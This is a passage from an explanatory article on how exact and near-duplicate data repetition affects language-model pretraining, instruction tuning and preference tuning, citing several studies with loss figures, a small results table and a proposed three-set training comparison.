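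Kazdan and colleagues' training runs also tested something narrower than the theory. The team lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise texts with the same meaning, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in. They pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of different sizes. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models but increasingly harmed larger ones. This supports the idea that repetition harms larger models more, but it doesn't show how much near-duplicates matter in fine-tuning.

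### Repetition in pretraining and fine-tuning

The harm from exact repeats also depends on how they are distributed. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the same sizes on data in which 10% of the tokens came from repeated documents. They kept this share fixed and varied the number of repeats, so one run might repeat a large set of documents ten times and another might repeat a tiny set a thousand times.

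Intermediate numbers of repeats did the most damage. The worst setting for each model and training length raised the loss by 1.0–4.2%. These increases matter because reducing the loss by a few percent takes a lot of extra computation. At its worst, with about 100 repeats, the largest model did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. This may be because a model can memorise a tiny set using little of its capacity and doesn't memorise a large set repeated only a few times, while a set in between takes up much of its capacity. The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest.

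These numbers don't carry over directly to instruction tuning, which starts from a pretrained model and uses far less data. Fine-tuning also repeats examples on purpose. Liu and colleagues made six passes over their 6,000 examples because the set was so small. Repeated passes keep each request's share of the training the same, but duplicates give some requests a larger share, so good results from many passes don't justify keeping duplicates.

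A generated pool often has a third kind of repetition, in which the same instruction comes with different responses. The evidence on this is mixed. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, going from one answer per question to 16 changed the average score as follows:

| Training questions | Deduplication | 1 answer | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Exact | 41.7 | 40.1 |
| Science | Exact | 35.0 | 36.2 |
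| Code | None | 39.8 | 41.3 |

Replacing about 94% of the questions with more answers to the remaining questions lowered the score by 1.6 points in one subject and raised it by more than a point in the other two subjects. The answers were long worked solutions, so each gave the model much more to learn from than the question did. A second answer to an instruction like "List three reasons to invest in bonds" would probably add less.

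The Ling Team got a slightly worse result when it repeated prompts with varied responses in preference tuning, and concluded that varied prompts were more useful. *Every FLOP Counts* gives no figures for this comparison either. Preference tuning may also benefit less from extra responses than ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions does.

A developer can separate these kinds of repetition with three training sets, each of which has the model process 40,000 examples:

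- 40,000 instructions with one response each, for one pass
- 10,000 instructions with one response each, for four passes
- 10,000 instructions with four responses each, for one pass

The first set takes the most instructions to build, and the second needs only a quarter as many responses as the others. If a model trained on the third set does as well as one trained on the first, extra responses are a good substitute for new instructions. Even then, it makes sense to remove the duplicates first and then choose which instructions get more responses. Otherwise, the number of responses depends on how often the generator repeats an instruction, with 744 going to *Pride and Prejudice*.
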